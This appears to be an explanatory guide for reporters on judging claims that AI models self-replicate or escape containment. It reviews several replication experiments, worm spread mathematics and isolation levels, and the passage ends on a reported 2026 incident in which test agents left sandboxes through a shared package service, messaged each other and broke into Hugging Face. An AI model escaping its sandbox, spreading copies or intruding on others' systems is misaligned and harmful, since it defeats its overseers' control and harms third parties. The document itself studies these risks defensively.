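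Inference is running on the new machine when that machine can answer a prompt by itself. Palisade's agents checked this by sending each new copy a request, according to Live Science. The machine needs enough memory to hold the weights and a processor fast enough to be useful. If it only passes queries back to the old machine, the model has extended its reach but has not replicated. Critics raised a similar objection in October 2026, after *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) described Anthropic's tests on cheap devices such as Android TV boxes. They said the controlling model had been running elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). An owner might notice inference from a busy processor, a slow or hot machine, or a higher electricity bill.

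A copy running on rented hardware needs money to cover the rent. Renting the two processors for Palisade's Qwen model around the clock would cost between $3,600 and $5,760 for a 30-day month. In RepliBench, models were good at choosing and renting servers and at handling cryptocurrency, and they had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. But all of them failed a simple bank-style identity check that required a selfie and a matching photo of a fake identity card. AISI expected newer image generators to make that much easier. A worm can avoid needing money for hardware by running on its victims' computers, so the attacker pays nothing for each new infection. Anyone who claims that a model spreads should therefore say whether it bought or stole its computing power, because banks and cloud companies have a chance to stop a purchase, but only the machine's owner is likely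 to notice a theft.

A copy survives removal if it is still running after its machine has restarted and after somebody has tried to delete it. METR's restart task tested only the restart, which is the easier part. An experiment in which nobody tries to delete the copy can't show whether it would survive deletion. In RepliBench, models had trouble setting up copies that would keep running reliably. In the summer 2025 results, they were still weaker at persistence and at replicating onto new machines than at getting money and computing power. In another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), models also faced significant obstacles to persistent replication, including difficulty retaining context. Defenders would look for programs that come back after deletion, scheduled jobs that nobody set up, and regular connections to an unknown machine.

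For the process to repeat, the copy has to make a working copy of its own without help. RepliBench includes a test of this, called recursive replication. One copy could come from a lucky run or a carefully prepared machine, so a second and third generation are much better evidence. Guan and colleagues' worm averaged 5.1 generations per run. Defenders can look for the same unfamiliar activity on machine after machine, with each attack coming from a machine that an earlier attack had reached.

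### Multiplying the links

Suppose that replication takes five steps and that a model succeeds at each 90% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all five 0.9⁵ of the time, or 59%. At 70% per step, it completes them 17% of the time. This is why a model can do well on separate tasks and badly on the whole chain. Zhou and Freeman found this pattern in models with up to 30 billion weights, which could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

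Retries can greatly raise the chance of success. If the 70% model gets a second attempt at any step it fails, its chance of passing each step rises to 91%, and its chance of finishing rises from 17% to 62%. If it gets no second attempts but can try the whole process once on each of ten machines, it has an 84% chance of succeeding on at least one. But a retry helps only if the model detects that it has failed and the failure hasn't alerted anyone.

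The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and often they are not. Suppose 70 out of 100 machines are old and badly protected, and the model succeeds at every step on those but fails at every step on the other 30. Its success rate at each step is still 70%, but its success rate for the whole chain is also 70%, not the calculated 17%. Retrying on the other 30 machines would not help. Retrying also doesn't help with an identity check that the model can't pass, because it will fail each time for the same reason.

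Multiplying published scores for separate tasks does not give a reliable probability that a model will replicate. The tests often allow several attempts, and the scores don't show whether the same weakness caused several of the failures. The multiplication can still illustrate how a model that does well on each task might fail to complete the whole process. An end-to-end test is better evidence, provided that its conditions resemble those in the claim.

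### When copies outpace removal

Even a model that can complete the whole chain won't necessarily spread far. How far it spreads depends on the reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists use for diseases. Here, R is the average number of new machines that each copy of the model takes over before somebody removes that copy.

If R is 2, each occupied machine leads to two more, so one machine leads to two, then four, then eight. If R is 0.8, 100 occupied machines lead to 80 new ones, then 64, then about 51, until the spread dies out. It can still do damage before then, because it reaches a total of 100 / (1 − 0.8), or 500 machines, including the original 100. If R is just below one, an outbreak that starts from many machines at once could be large even while it is dying out.

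If a copy tries k machines before somebody removes it, and each try succeeds with probability p, then R, the average number of new copies it makes, is k × p. The model with a 59% chance of completing the chain needs two tries per copy to get R above one, and the model with a 17% chance needs six. A low success rate therefore offers little protection if attempts take little effort and nobody notices the failures. Defenders can lower p by securing machines, or lower k by finding copies sooner. R also falls as the copies run out of suitable machines.

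How fast the copies multiply depends on R and on the generation time, T, the time between a copy starting up and its own copies starting up. For R above one, the doubling time is T × ln 2 / ln R, where ln is the natural logarithm. If T is one day, the number of newly occupied machines doubles every day when R is 2, every 1.7 days when R is 1.5, and about once a week when R is 1.1. When R is near one, a small change in it makes a large difference to how long defenders have to respond.

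In Guan and colleagues' seven-day runs, one starting machine led to 20.4 more on average. Nobody removed the worm during the runs, so they don't provide a direct measurement of R, but their growth rate can be used for a rough estimate. If the growth had been steady, the number of occupied machines would have doubled about every 1.6 days, which corresponds to a rate of ln(21.4) / 7, or about 0.44 new machines per occupied machine per day. R is that rate multiplied by the average number of days before removal, so to keep R below one on that network, defenders would have had to clean each machine within about 2.3 days on average.

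That figure doesn't carry over to the internet. The researchers planted common flaws throughout their network, and a worm that had to search for weak machines would probably spread more slowly. But their worm had only 33 machines to attack and must eventually have started to run out of targets, so its early growth was probably faster than the average and would have left defenders less time.

A slow start can also mislead people about how far a model could spread. Zhou and Freeman expect that a model spreading across cheap household devices might take days to double. If it doubled every three days and never ran short of devices, it would go from one device to about a thousand in a month and about a million in two. A reporter who hears that something is "spreading exponentially" should ask for counts on at least several dates, because a single large count doesn't show whether the outbreak is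 growing or dying out.

### Are large models too big to spread?

Other experts agree with Hintze that size would hold a large model back. Live Science quotes Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, as saying that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because it needs too much hardware. Experts in the same article also expected moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's monitored network to produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

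This is a good argument about the strongest hosted models, and Air and colleagues accept much of it. They note that such a model would first have to steal or recreate its own weights, and might then need specialised equipment to run. Transfer times also support the argument. Sending a 1,000-gigabyte file at 100 megabits per second would take most of a day, and the receiving machine would have to be able to run the model.

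The usual reply is that the copy doesn't have to be the strongest model. A model file's size in bytes is roughly the number of weights times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 9 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film file. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about six minutes, and few people would notice the transfer. Air and colleagues had a model with 27 billion weights copy itself across four machines on three continents, and models of that size fit on a high-end consumer graphics card.

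Small models are usually less capable, so the reply works only if they can also complete the chain. In Anthropic's simplified tests, end-to-end replication required a model at least as capable as GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators might be possible soon after. However, Anthropic had removed some of the security steps from the tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report. A small model that reached GLM-5.2's level in those tests might still fail on a properly protected device.

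Guan and colleagues give a reason to think small models could do this sooner. They argue that earlier researchers underestimated these models because the models lacked knowledge, not reasoning ability. So the team built software that divided an attack into phases, recorded discoveries, and gave the model technical guidance when it needed it. With that help, a model running on a single GPU completed the chain many times. A test of a small model with only basic software around it may therefore understate what a skilled attacker could do with the same model.

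Downloadable models are catching up as well. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another recent open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Neither model is small in Zhou and Freeman's sense, but an ability found only in one company's closed model is likely to appear in a downloadable one before long, and nobody will then need to steal weights to get that level of ability.

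The argument that size makes a model conspicuous holds up better than the argument that size makes it immovable. A small file can travel unnoticed, but the model still has to find machines, get into them and run on them, and each of those steps leaves traces. Nobody knows how well an attacker could hide them. Guan and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question, because they left out features that would have helped their worm avoid detection so as not to make it more useful to criminals.

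A model's size is therefore a strong reason to doubt a claim that a leading hosted model is copying itself around the internet, but a weak reason to doubt the same claim about a small open-weight model. A reporter can't apply this objection without knowing which model the claim is about.

### Questions for each link

Someone who has watched a model replicate, or examined the machines afterwards, should be able to answer most of these questions. A claim with answers to only the first few may describe a break-in or a single copy, but not a model that is spreading.

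| Link | Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Which model was it, and how did it get its weights? | The model's name, and a download record or the developer's confirmation of a theft |
| Getting access | Whose machine was it, and had anyone weakened its defences or supplied a password? | The owner's account and the machine's login records |
| Moving the weights | How big was the file, and how long did it take to arrive? | Network records that fit the size of the file and the speed of the connection |
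| Running inference | Did the new machine run the model itself or send its queries elsewhere? | A reply from the copy after somebody has cut its link to the original |
| Obtaining money or computing power | Who paid for the computing, or whose computers did the model use? | Bills, account records or the names of affected owners |
| Surviving removal | Did anyone try to remove the copy, and was it still running afterwards? | An incident responder's record of what they deleted and what came back |
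| Repeating | Did the copy make another working copy without help, and how many generations followed? | Logs from each generation, and counts of occupied machines on several dates |

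## How to read a self-replication experiment

Between December 2024 and October 2026, four research teams published experiments that people now cite as proof that AI can copy itself. Their success rates don't belong on one scale. In an Anthropic test, a system reached every target in four trials out of five, although no model had copied itself. In a study by the research group Palisade, one model copied itself onto another machine in as few as 6% of attempts, and that is better evidence of replication. Five questions bring out the differences:

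1. Did somebody tell the model to replicate?
2. Which steps did the researchers do for it?
3. How weak were the targets?
4. Did the model that did the work copy itself, or a different model?
5. How many trials succeeded, and out of how many?

A model that replicates when instructed to has shown that it can, but not whether it would do so unasked. This difference matters a great deal for claims about an AI acting on its own, but hardly at all for claims about crime, because a criminal would give the instruction. Researchers set replication as the task in all four experiments, so the success rates are not evidence that models are inclined to spread.

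Some of the help that researchers give an agent is copied along with it, such as a tool that installs the agent on a new machine. An attacker could write such a tool too. But a copy on a stranger's computer wouldn't have a password supplied in advance or a server that the researchers keep running, so a result that depends on help of this kind is weaker evidence of what would happen outside the laboratory.

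A group of targets can be unrealistic even if each one is realistic. A planted flaw may be common in real companies, but a real network has it on a few machines among many secure ones, while a test network may have a flaw on every machine. It also matters whether any person or security software was trying to stop the attack.

For replication to continue on its own, the copy has to be able to do to another machine what the original did to the copy's machine. If a capable model installs a weaker one, the weaker model may be unable to do this. The process then stops after one generation, or continues only while the capable model keeps directing it from elsewhere.

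Four successes in five trials is an 80% success rate, but with so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to 99%. A reader should also check what the researchers counted as a success, and whether a number describes the average run or the best one.

### Copying files on request

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a paper titled *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. "Frontier" usually means the most advanced models available. The two models in the paper were open-weight, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and one from Alibaba, according to notes on the paper that the blogger bernardogv published under the same title.

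The researchers connected each model to a command line and told it to replicate. They counted a trial as a success only if the new copy was separate from the original, worked the same way and kept running. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's model in 90%.

The team's larger study, from March 2025, tested 32 AI systems, and 11 succeeded. The smallest of these had 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer. The researchers presented this as a challenge to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models on related tasks and concluded that the models posed little risk of self-replication.

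Critics objected that copying files on request crosses no red line. The model had to find and copy files, check which network ports were free, write short scripts and read error messages. System administrators do this every day, and a short program without AI could do the copying. The model also didn't have to get into anyone else's computer.

In March 2024, a group of leading AI scientists meeting in Beijing declared that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Whether the Fudan models crossed that line depends on how one reads it. They had approval, since the researchers had asked them to copy themselves. But the declaration is about what a system is able to do, and a model that can copy itself when asked has most of what it would need to do so unprompted. The Fudan team could therefore fairly claim that the models had the ability,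 but couldn't claim from these trials that anyone had lost control of them.

The 2025 paper goes further by reporting some cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction to do so. Unlike most of the trials, these cases bear on whether a system is inclined to copy itself. To interpret them, a reader would want to know what goal the researchers had given the system, whether copying was an obvious way to reach it, and how many other trials with the same goal ended without a copy.

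The objection that self-replication is trivial holds for a machine that somebody has already set up to run models, but it is weaker for unfamiliar machines. In the AI worm experiment of June 2026, the model kept making syntax errors when it tried to install the software it needed on unfamiliar machines, and Guan and colleagues had to write special tools to get it past that step. They also point out that earlier replication tests left out breaking into other people's machines.

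### Breaking in before copying

In May 2026, Palisade Research added the break-in. The agent had to find a weakness in a web application on another machine, use it to get login details, and set up a running model there with a copy of the agent software and the original instructions. The copy could then attack the next machine.

The researchers planted one of four kinds of weakness in each target:

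- a faulty password check that an attacker can get around
- a page that runs text typed by a visitor as though it were part of the site's own code
- a form that passes a visitor's text to the database as a command
- a page that fails to check whether the visitor has permission to see it

All four flaws are familiar to anyone who tests websites professionally, and a competent administrator would have fixed them. Each target also had a GPU able to run the model, and the agent software ran the agent's commands without asking for human approval.

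Palisade Research reports separate success rates for models that copied themselves and models that copied a different model. Among the Qwen models that copied themselves, the 122-billion-weight version succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts and a 27-billion-weight version succeeded in 33%. The hosted models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 81% and 33% of attempts, but they were installing Qwen's weights, not their own.

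Headlines are most likely to quote the 81% figure, which is a good measure of how well a hosted model can break into weak servers and install software on them. That ability is worrying, but only the lower rates can support a claim that a model replicated itself. One of those rates is striking because a model that runs on a single data-centre GPU did as well as GPT-5.4.

The newer Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, beat an older one with more than four times as many. But the larger model uses only about 10 billion of its weights for any given word, as the "A10B" in its full name indicates, while the smaller one uses all 27 billion. Some of the difference may come from that rather than from a few months' progress, so the results alone don't show that small models are overtaking large ones.

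The researchers also showed that each copy can go on to make another, forming a chain. Of the study's results, this comes closest to the strict meaning of self-replication. It shows that chains are possible but gives much less evidence of how often they would occur. If a model succeeds in a third of its attempts and gets no retries, it would achieve three successes in a row about once in 27 runs.

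The security experts interviewed by Live Science did not dispute that the agents had copied themselves, but they doubted that this would go unnoticed on a monitored network, which the study did not test. The results don't show how far the 33% success rate would fall if the targets had intrusion detection, or if only one machine in fifty had an exploitable flaw. A fair one-sentence summary would be that an open-weight model, when told to replicate, broke into deliberately weak servers and copied itself there in a third of attempts.

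### A week on a vulnerable network

In the AI worm study, Guan and colleagues tested their agent on a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines running different versions of Linux and Windows. The machines included servers, workstations and the kind of small device that controls a building or a printer. Each had at least one planted weakness. Some were known software flaws, including the one that WannaCry used in 2017, and others were careless practices such as leaving a default password in place. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started a single agent, told it nothing about the network and left it alone for seven days.

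On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The paper reports that the worm gained full control of 73.8% of the network. That appears to be a mistake, because 23.1 of the network's 33 machines is 70%, while 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses is 73.8%. The difference is small, but reporters can catch much larger mistakes by checking percentages against the raw numbers.

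The averages hide many failures. The worm found the right weakness in 82% of attempts and gained control in 44%. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, it had chosen a suitable method but written faulty code. It reached its totals because there were many copies, and when one stopped attacking a difficult machine, another tried something different. The paper reports "up to 7 generations", but only two of the 15 runs got that far.

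Before counting a success, Guan and colleagues checked the machine directly to confirm that a new copy of the worm was running. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so its own records could have been wrong.

The researchers also helped the worm a great deal by supplying software that gave attack guidance when the model needed it and tools that handled most of the installation. With those tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. The software went along with each copy, so it is fair to count it as part of the worm, but the result reflects the model and the software together. Somebody who downloaded the same model and told it to spread without that software would probably not get the same result.

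#### Whose computers did the thinking?

The design is most alarming because the worm is meant to run its language model on the GPUs it captures. The attacker would therefore need no account with an AI company, and defenders would have no central server to switch off.

The main runs did not fully test whether the worm could get a language model running on a machine it captured. The network had five machines designated as having GPUs, but the researchers had only 30 real GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once, so they served all of the worm's inference from a shared pool. When the worm captured one of the five machines, it launched extra agents there but did not have to get a language model running. The researchers tested that step separately, with real GPUs attached, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

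The paper contains evidence that the worm can spread for a week and that it can install its own model on captured hardware, but it doesn't include a week-long run in which the worm used only captured hardware. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that the shared pool did not inflate the number of infections, because the worm could always fall back on an inference server it had set up earlier. But they concede that the pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who started with one GPU, because queries could pile up there.

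Even with that advantage, the worm spread slowly. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. WannaCry, which replayed one fixed attack, spread far faster. The number of machines the worm infected rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off, so a doubling time calculated from the total describes the growth only loosely.

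The worm's advantage over WannaCry was flexibility. The researchers included three machines whose weaknesses became public only in April and May 2026, after the worm's model had finished training. Given published information about those flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. This result probably matters more than any of the totals to a company that usually takes a month to install security updates.

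No security software was running on the network, and every machine could reach all the others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment as stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation.

 

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also lists ordinary measures that would still interrupt the worm's spread: dividing a network into parts, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and installing updates. Guan and colleagues agree with most of this and call their flat network a worst case. They also describe the traces their worm left, such as regular connections on unusual ports and the same login details appearing on machine after machine, though they had not tried to hide the worm.

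### Replication on cheap devices

Anthropic's October 2026 study attracted the most criticism, partly because its three tests are easy to confuse. Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether a model could replicate without data-centre hardware, on devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They tested whether a small model can get itself running on unfamiliar hardware, whether cheap devices can jointly run a larger model, and whether an agent can spread from device to device.

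In the hardware test, a model with 9 billion weights got inference running on 8 of 9 types of device. This supports the claim that a small model can work out how to use unfamiliar equipment, which an ordinary worm can't do. The test did not require the model to break into anything.

To test a model shared across devices, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes at about $55 each and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion weights, on them. The model was too big for each box's 4 gigabytes of memory, so each box held part of it and passed its results to the others. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. As 林 (2026) points out in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*, the researchers chose, connected and configured the boxes themselves. The test therefore shows that a model can run on such boxes, but not how it would get onto them.

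At that speed, a 300-word answer takes about 17 minutes, and a full day yields about 34,000 tokens. If an agent needed 200 calls to take over one device and wrote 300 tokens in each, it would spend nearly two days writing, plus any time it needed to read. This fits the researchers' expectation that such a replicator might take days to double.

The spreading test did not use the television boxes. It ran on eight simulated Android devices in the cloud, behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, got all eight of them running a language model in four of five trials. Three conditions limit what this means:

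- Each device had a debugging port open, a connection that developers use for maintenance, and it asked for no login. The agent therefore didn't have to break in.
- GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout. It chose the actions, moved the files and dealt with the errors from there.
- The model that it installed was Llama3.1-8B, which is older and far smaller. The test system checked that each new device was answering and then started an agent to continue the work.

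By the strict definition, nothing in this test replicated itself. GLM-5.2 installed a different model on eight open devices, and switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread. According to 林, three smaller models given the same test (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-Coder-Next) did not get any devices working.

#### What the critics said and what the researchers had conceded

The Dispute Index names Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, as Anthropic's opponent in the argument that followed. According to the index, critics argue that the researchers simplified the experiments and ran the controlling model elsewhere, and that the results do not show self-replication.

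All three are correct, and the researchers had already acknowledged most of this. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that they described their results as an upper bound because of the missing login and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Zhou and Freeman also described their evaluations as simplified.

The remaining dispute is mostly about presentation. The study's title says that AI models "may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter", which a reader could easily take as a statement about the present. The first sentence says that small models may be months away from it. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, follows the text, and its headline is more accurate than Anthropic's own because it includes the word "soon". Readers may also suspect Anthropic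 of gaining from alarming results, though a company with that motive would have done better to leave out the concessions.

The test left out the login, which is realistic for some Android television boxes because they leave the factory with the debugging port open. 林 cites an August 2026 analysis by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It found that the operators of a criminal network called Kimwolf had been using such ports to install malware on boxes in people's homes. No language model was involved. Leaving out the login would be unrealistic for an office computer or a well-made router, so the test can't support a claim about connected devices in general.

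The objection about the separate server is harder to answer because it concerns the study's main subject. A replicator without a data centre needs a model small enough to run on the devices and good enough to direct the spread. In the study, GLM-5.2 directed the spread from a separate server, while Llama3.1-8B, which was small enough to run on the devices, did not direct any of it.

A model can run on a device without doing its job correctly, as a small test by Saxton illustrates. He put a model with 1 billion weights on the small computer that runs some of his household devices, and gave it three rules and a list of three things it was allowed to control. The model ran and followed the rules, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. The test lasted one evening and used one very small model, so it proves little about models of 9 or 26 billion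 weights.

#### How much could two million devices do?

The press has also reported a larger number, that two million hijacked devices could together produce 80,000 tokens per second. At the measured speed, a group of 15 devices produces 0.39 tokens per second. Two million devices make about 133,000 such groups, which would together produce about 52,000 tokens per second. To reach 80,000, every group would have to run about 50% faster than the real boxes did, or manage with ten devices instead of 15. Anyone who wants to print the higher figure should first find out which of these it is based on.

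Both totals describe 133,000 slow copies of a model rather than one fast copy, so no single copy could answer sooner than the 15 boxes in the laboratory. They also assume that the boxes in a group exchange data as quickly as the laboratory boxes did. Hijacked boxes in different homes would have to exchange data over the internet, which would probably slow them down further.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

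Zhou and Freeman expect models with up to 30 billion weights to match GLM-5.2 on the simplified tests by the end of 2026. Readers can soon check this prediction, which assumes that small models keep improving at their historical rate and covers only test scores. A small model could reach that score on a laboratory server and still be too slow or unreliable to direct an attack from a television box.

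In October, GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in most trials, while the three smaller models reached none. But a model that gets most steps right can still fail nearly every run, so the zeros don't show how far the smaller models fell short, or whether success was a few months away or much further off.

The most recent evidence is indirect. In the November 2026 test, Hintze asked language models to write a program that trains a tiny model to reproduce that program. Five of the nine flagship models wrote versions that worked, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Hintze also ran another 18 models with up to 30 billion weights locally in compressed form, and all of them failed.

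Some of this favours the forecast, because two models of about the right size did something that two of the flagship models, Grok 4.7 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, did not manage in five rounds. Gemma 4 31B is just over the 30-billion-parameter limit, though. Hintze still thinks the results suggest that only flagship models and the biggest open-weight ones can do this so far.

The results are too uneven to show a trend, though. Qwen3.8 27B failed where Qwen3.6 27B succeeded. Several of the larger local models got only one conversation each, so their failures could be bad luck. Writing a program of under two thousand characters also has little in common with installing a language model on eight unfamiliar devices and recovering from whatever goes wrong.

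Earlier studies give the forecast more support. In Palisade Research's tests, a model with 27 billion weights had already broken into servers and copied itself in a third of attempts, though those servers had data-centre GPUs. Anthropic's test left out the break-in. Guan and colleagues got a worm to spread for a week with a 2025 open-weight model that fits on one GPU, because they had built good software around it. If the software matters as much as they think, a small model with the right tools might match GLM-5.2 on Anthropic's test without being any better than the models of last October.

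As of early December, the forecast is plausible but unconfirmed. The direct way to settle it is to repeat the eight-device test with the newest models under 30 billion weights, under the same conditions as GLM-5.2 and with many more than five trials. A pass would confirm the prediction about scores. To show that a small model can replicate itself, the researchers would also have to shut down the outside server, let the model run on the devices it had taken over, and see whether it reached the next one.

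### The four experiments compared

The last column covers only the spreading test, because the other two parts of Anthropic's study did not involve moving between devices.

| Question | Fudan, 2024 and 2025 | Palisade, May 2026 | AI worm, June 2026 | Anthropic's eight devices, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did somebody tell it to replicate? | Yes, apart from some cases in the 2025 study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
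| Which steps did the researchers do? | Supplied a command line and agent software | Supplied agent software that approved every command, and targets with suitable GPUs | Supplied attack guidance and installation tools, which travelled with the worm, and a shared pool of GPUs, which did not | Ran the steering model on its own server and started each new agent |
| How weak were the targets? | No break-in required | One of four planted weaknesses in each; no intrusion detection | At least one planted weakness on all 33 machines; no active defence | A debugging port open on every device, with no login |
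| Did the model copy itself? | Yes | Qwen did; Claude and GPT copied Qwen | The agent software did; the model was copied only in a separate test | No; GLM-5.2 installed Llama3.1-8B |
| How many trials succeeded? | 50% and 90% for two models in 2024; 11 of 32 systems in 2025 | 6–19% and 33% for Qwen; 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.4 | 20.4 machines on average over 15 runs; the model installed in 22 of 32 attempts | All eight devices in 4 of 5 trials |

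## How to check a claim that a model was isolated or escaped

In 2026, four AI companies confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, and many headlines called these escapes. "Escape" can mean that an agent sent commands to computers outside its test environment, or that a model's weights left its developer's storage. A developer can shut down the model to stop an agent, but it can't recall weights that somebody else holds. The public accounts of the 2026 incidents all describe agents acting outside their test environments, and none reports that weights left the developer's storage.

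People confuse escaping a sandbox with copying the model's weights partly because they picture the model running inside the sandbox. Usually only its commands run there, while the weights stay on servers elsewhere. An agent that breaks out can therefore reach many more computers without getting closer to its own weights, unless it can reach them through the developer's network.

### Four degrees of isolation

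| Degree | What it prevents | What it costs | What still gets across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | Programs reading other files or taking over the computer they run on | Some speed, and some programs won't run | Anything that exploits a flaw in the sandbox, or in a service it shares with other systems |
| Filtered network | Connections to destinations that aren't on an approved list | Staff time to maintain the list, and tools that fail when a destination is missing | Requests that an approved service passes on; tampered software updates; mistakes in the rules |
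| Separate network | Any direct route to the internet or the company's other systems | A second set of equipment and accounts | Administrators' laptops; suppliers' maintenance links; a cable or setting that joins the networks by mistake |
| Air gap with controlled transfer of media | Any network connection | Staff must check and carry in every file, so updates arrive late and nobody can work remotely | People; memory sticks; updates or equipment that somebody tampered with before delivery |

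A system described as "isolated" may still have an indirect connection to the internet. In July, OpenAI used the phrase "highly isolated environment" for a sandbox on a filtered network. The agents inside could install software through a service that had its own internet connection, and they got out through that service.

Malware can cross even an air gap, as the Stuxnet worm did. Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, but Stuxnet could travel on USB memory sticks. The security company Symantec traced the early infections to five organisations in Iran, and the worm probably reached the plant through suppliers. It also spread more widely, and Symantec eventually counted about 100,000 infected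 computers.

Crossing the air gap was difficult. The attackers used several previously unknown software flaws and detailed knowledge of the plant, and they had to build their instructions into the worm because they couldn't count on sending it new ones. An air gap therefore keeps out most attackers, though not a determined state. A memory stick can hold a small model's weights, but somebody has to plug it in, so if somebody claims that a model crossed an air gap, a reporter should ask which person or device carried it.

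For the weights themselves, the usual yardstick is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. They define five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
- SL3: criminal gangs and the company's own insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies
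- SL5: those agencies' highest-priority operations

A reporter who hears that a company's weights are secure can use these levels to ask which attackers they are secure against. An agent that already runs commands inside a company's network is more like an insider than an outside hacker, so a developer below SL3 can't offer much reassurance that its weights are safe from such an agent. But the levels don't rate test sandboxes, and a company could guard its weights well while running its agents in a sandbox they could escape.

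A model that was answering the public's questions at the time of its alleged escape cannot have "broken out of an air-gapped system". A company can air-gap stored weights, but few commercial models could work behind an air gap, because customers reach them over the internet. Agents need even more connections, because people use them to read websites, install software and work in online accounts. However, an intelligence agency can run a model on its own closed network, and anyone can run a small open-weight model on a disconnected laptop.

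Developers can isolate a test from the internet, but this makes it less useful. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, and the UK's AISI wanted to know what agents could do with the internet access that a human attacker would have. When OpenAI tightened its controls in July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, it acknowledged that this came "at the cost of research velocity".

### Six questions to ask

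1. What connection existed? "No internet access" often means no direct access. Ask what the test system could reach, and what those services could reach in turn.
2. Who set it up? Several developers pay outside firms to build tests, and may not have checked the firm's settings.
3. What did the testers tell the model? They may have asked it to escape, listed systems that were off limits, or told it that everything was a simulation.
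4. Which safeguards had they turned off? Testers who measure hacking ability usually remove filters that protect the public version.
5. What left the environment: actions, data or weights?
6. Who else confirms it, such as the victim or an investigator with the transcripts? Ten news articles based on one company's statement add no confirmation.

### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. Staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and access keys), but no sign that anyone had altered the public models on the site.

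Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own agents. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, and others on a more capable model. OpenAI first called the more capable one a "pre-release model", but later said it was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

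OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In each task, the agent has to break into a program and retrieve secret data called the flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

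The agents were not supposed to talk to each other. Each had its own sandbox without direct internet access and could install software only through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's network. But they all shared Artifactory, which could fetch files from the internet.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used it to get online. An internal team noticed signs of both. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents that were using the service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory until it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

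*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did next. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on a new message board, where the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents started with user credentials already exposed online and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the production "workers" that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

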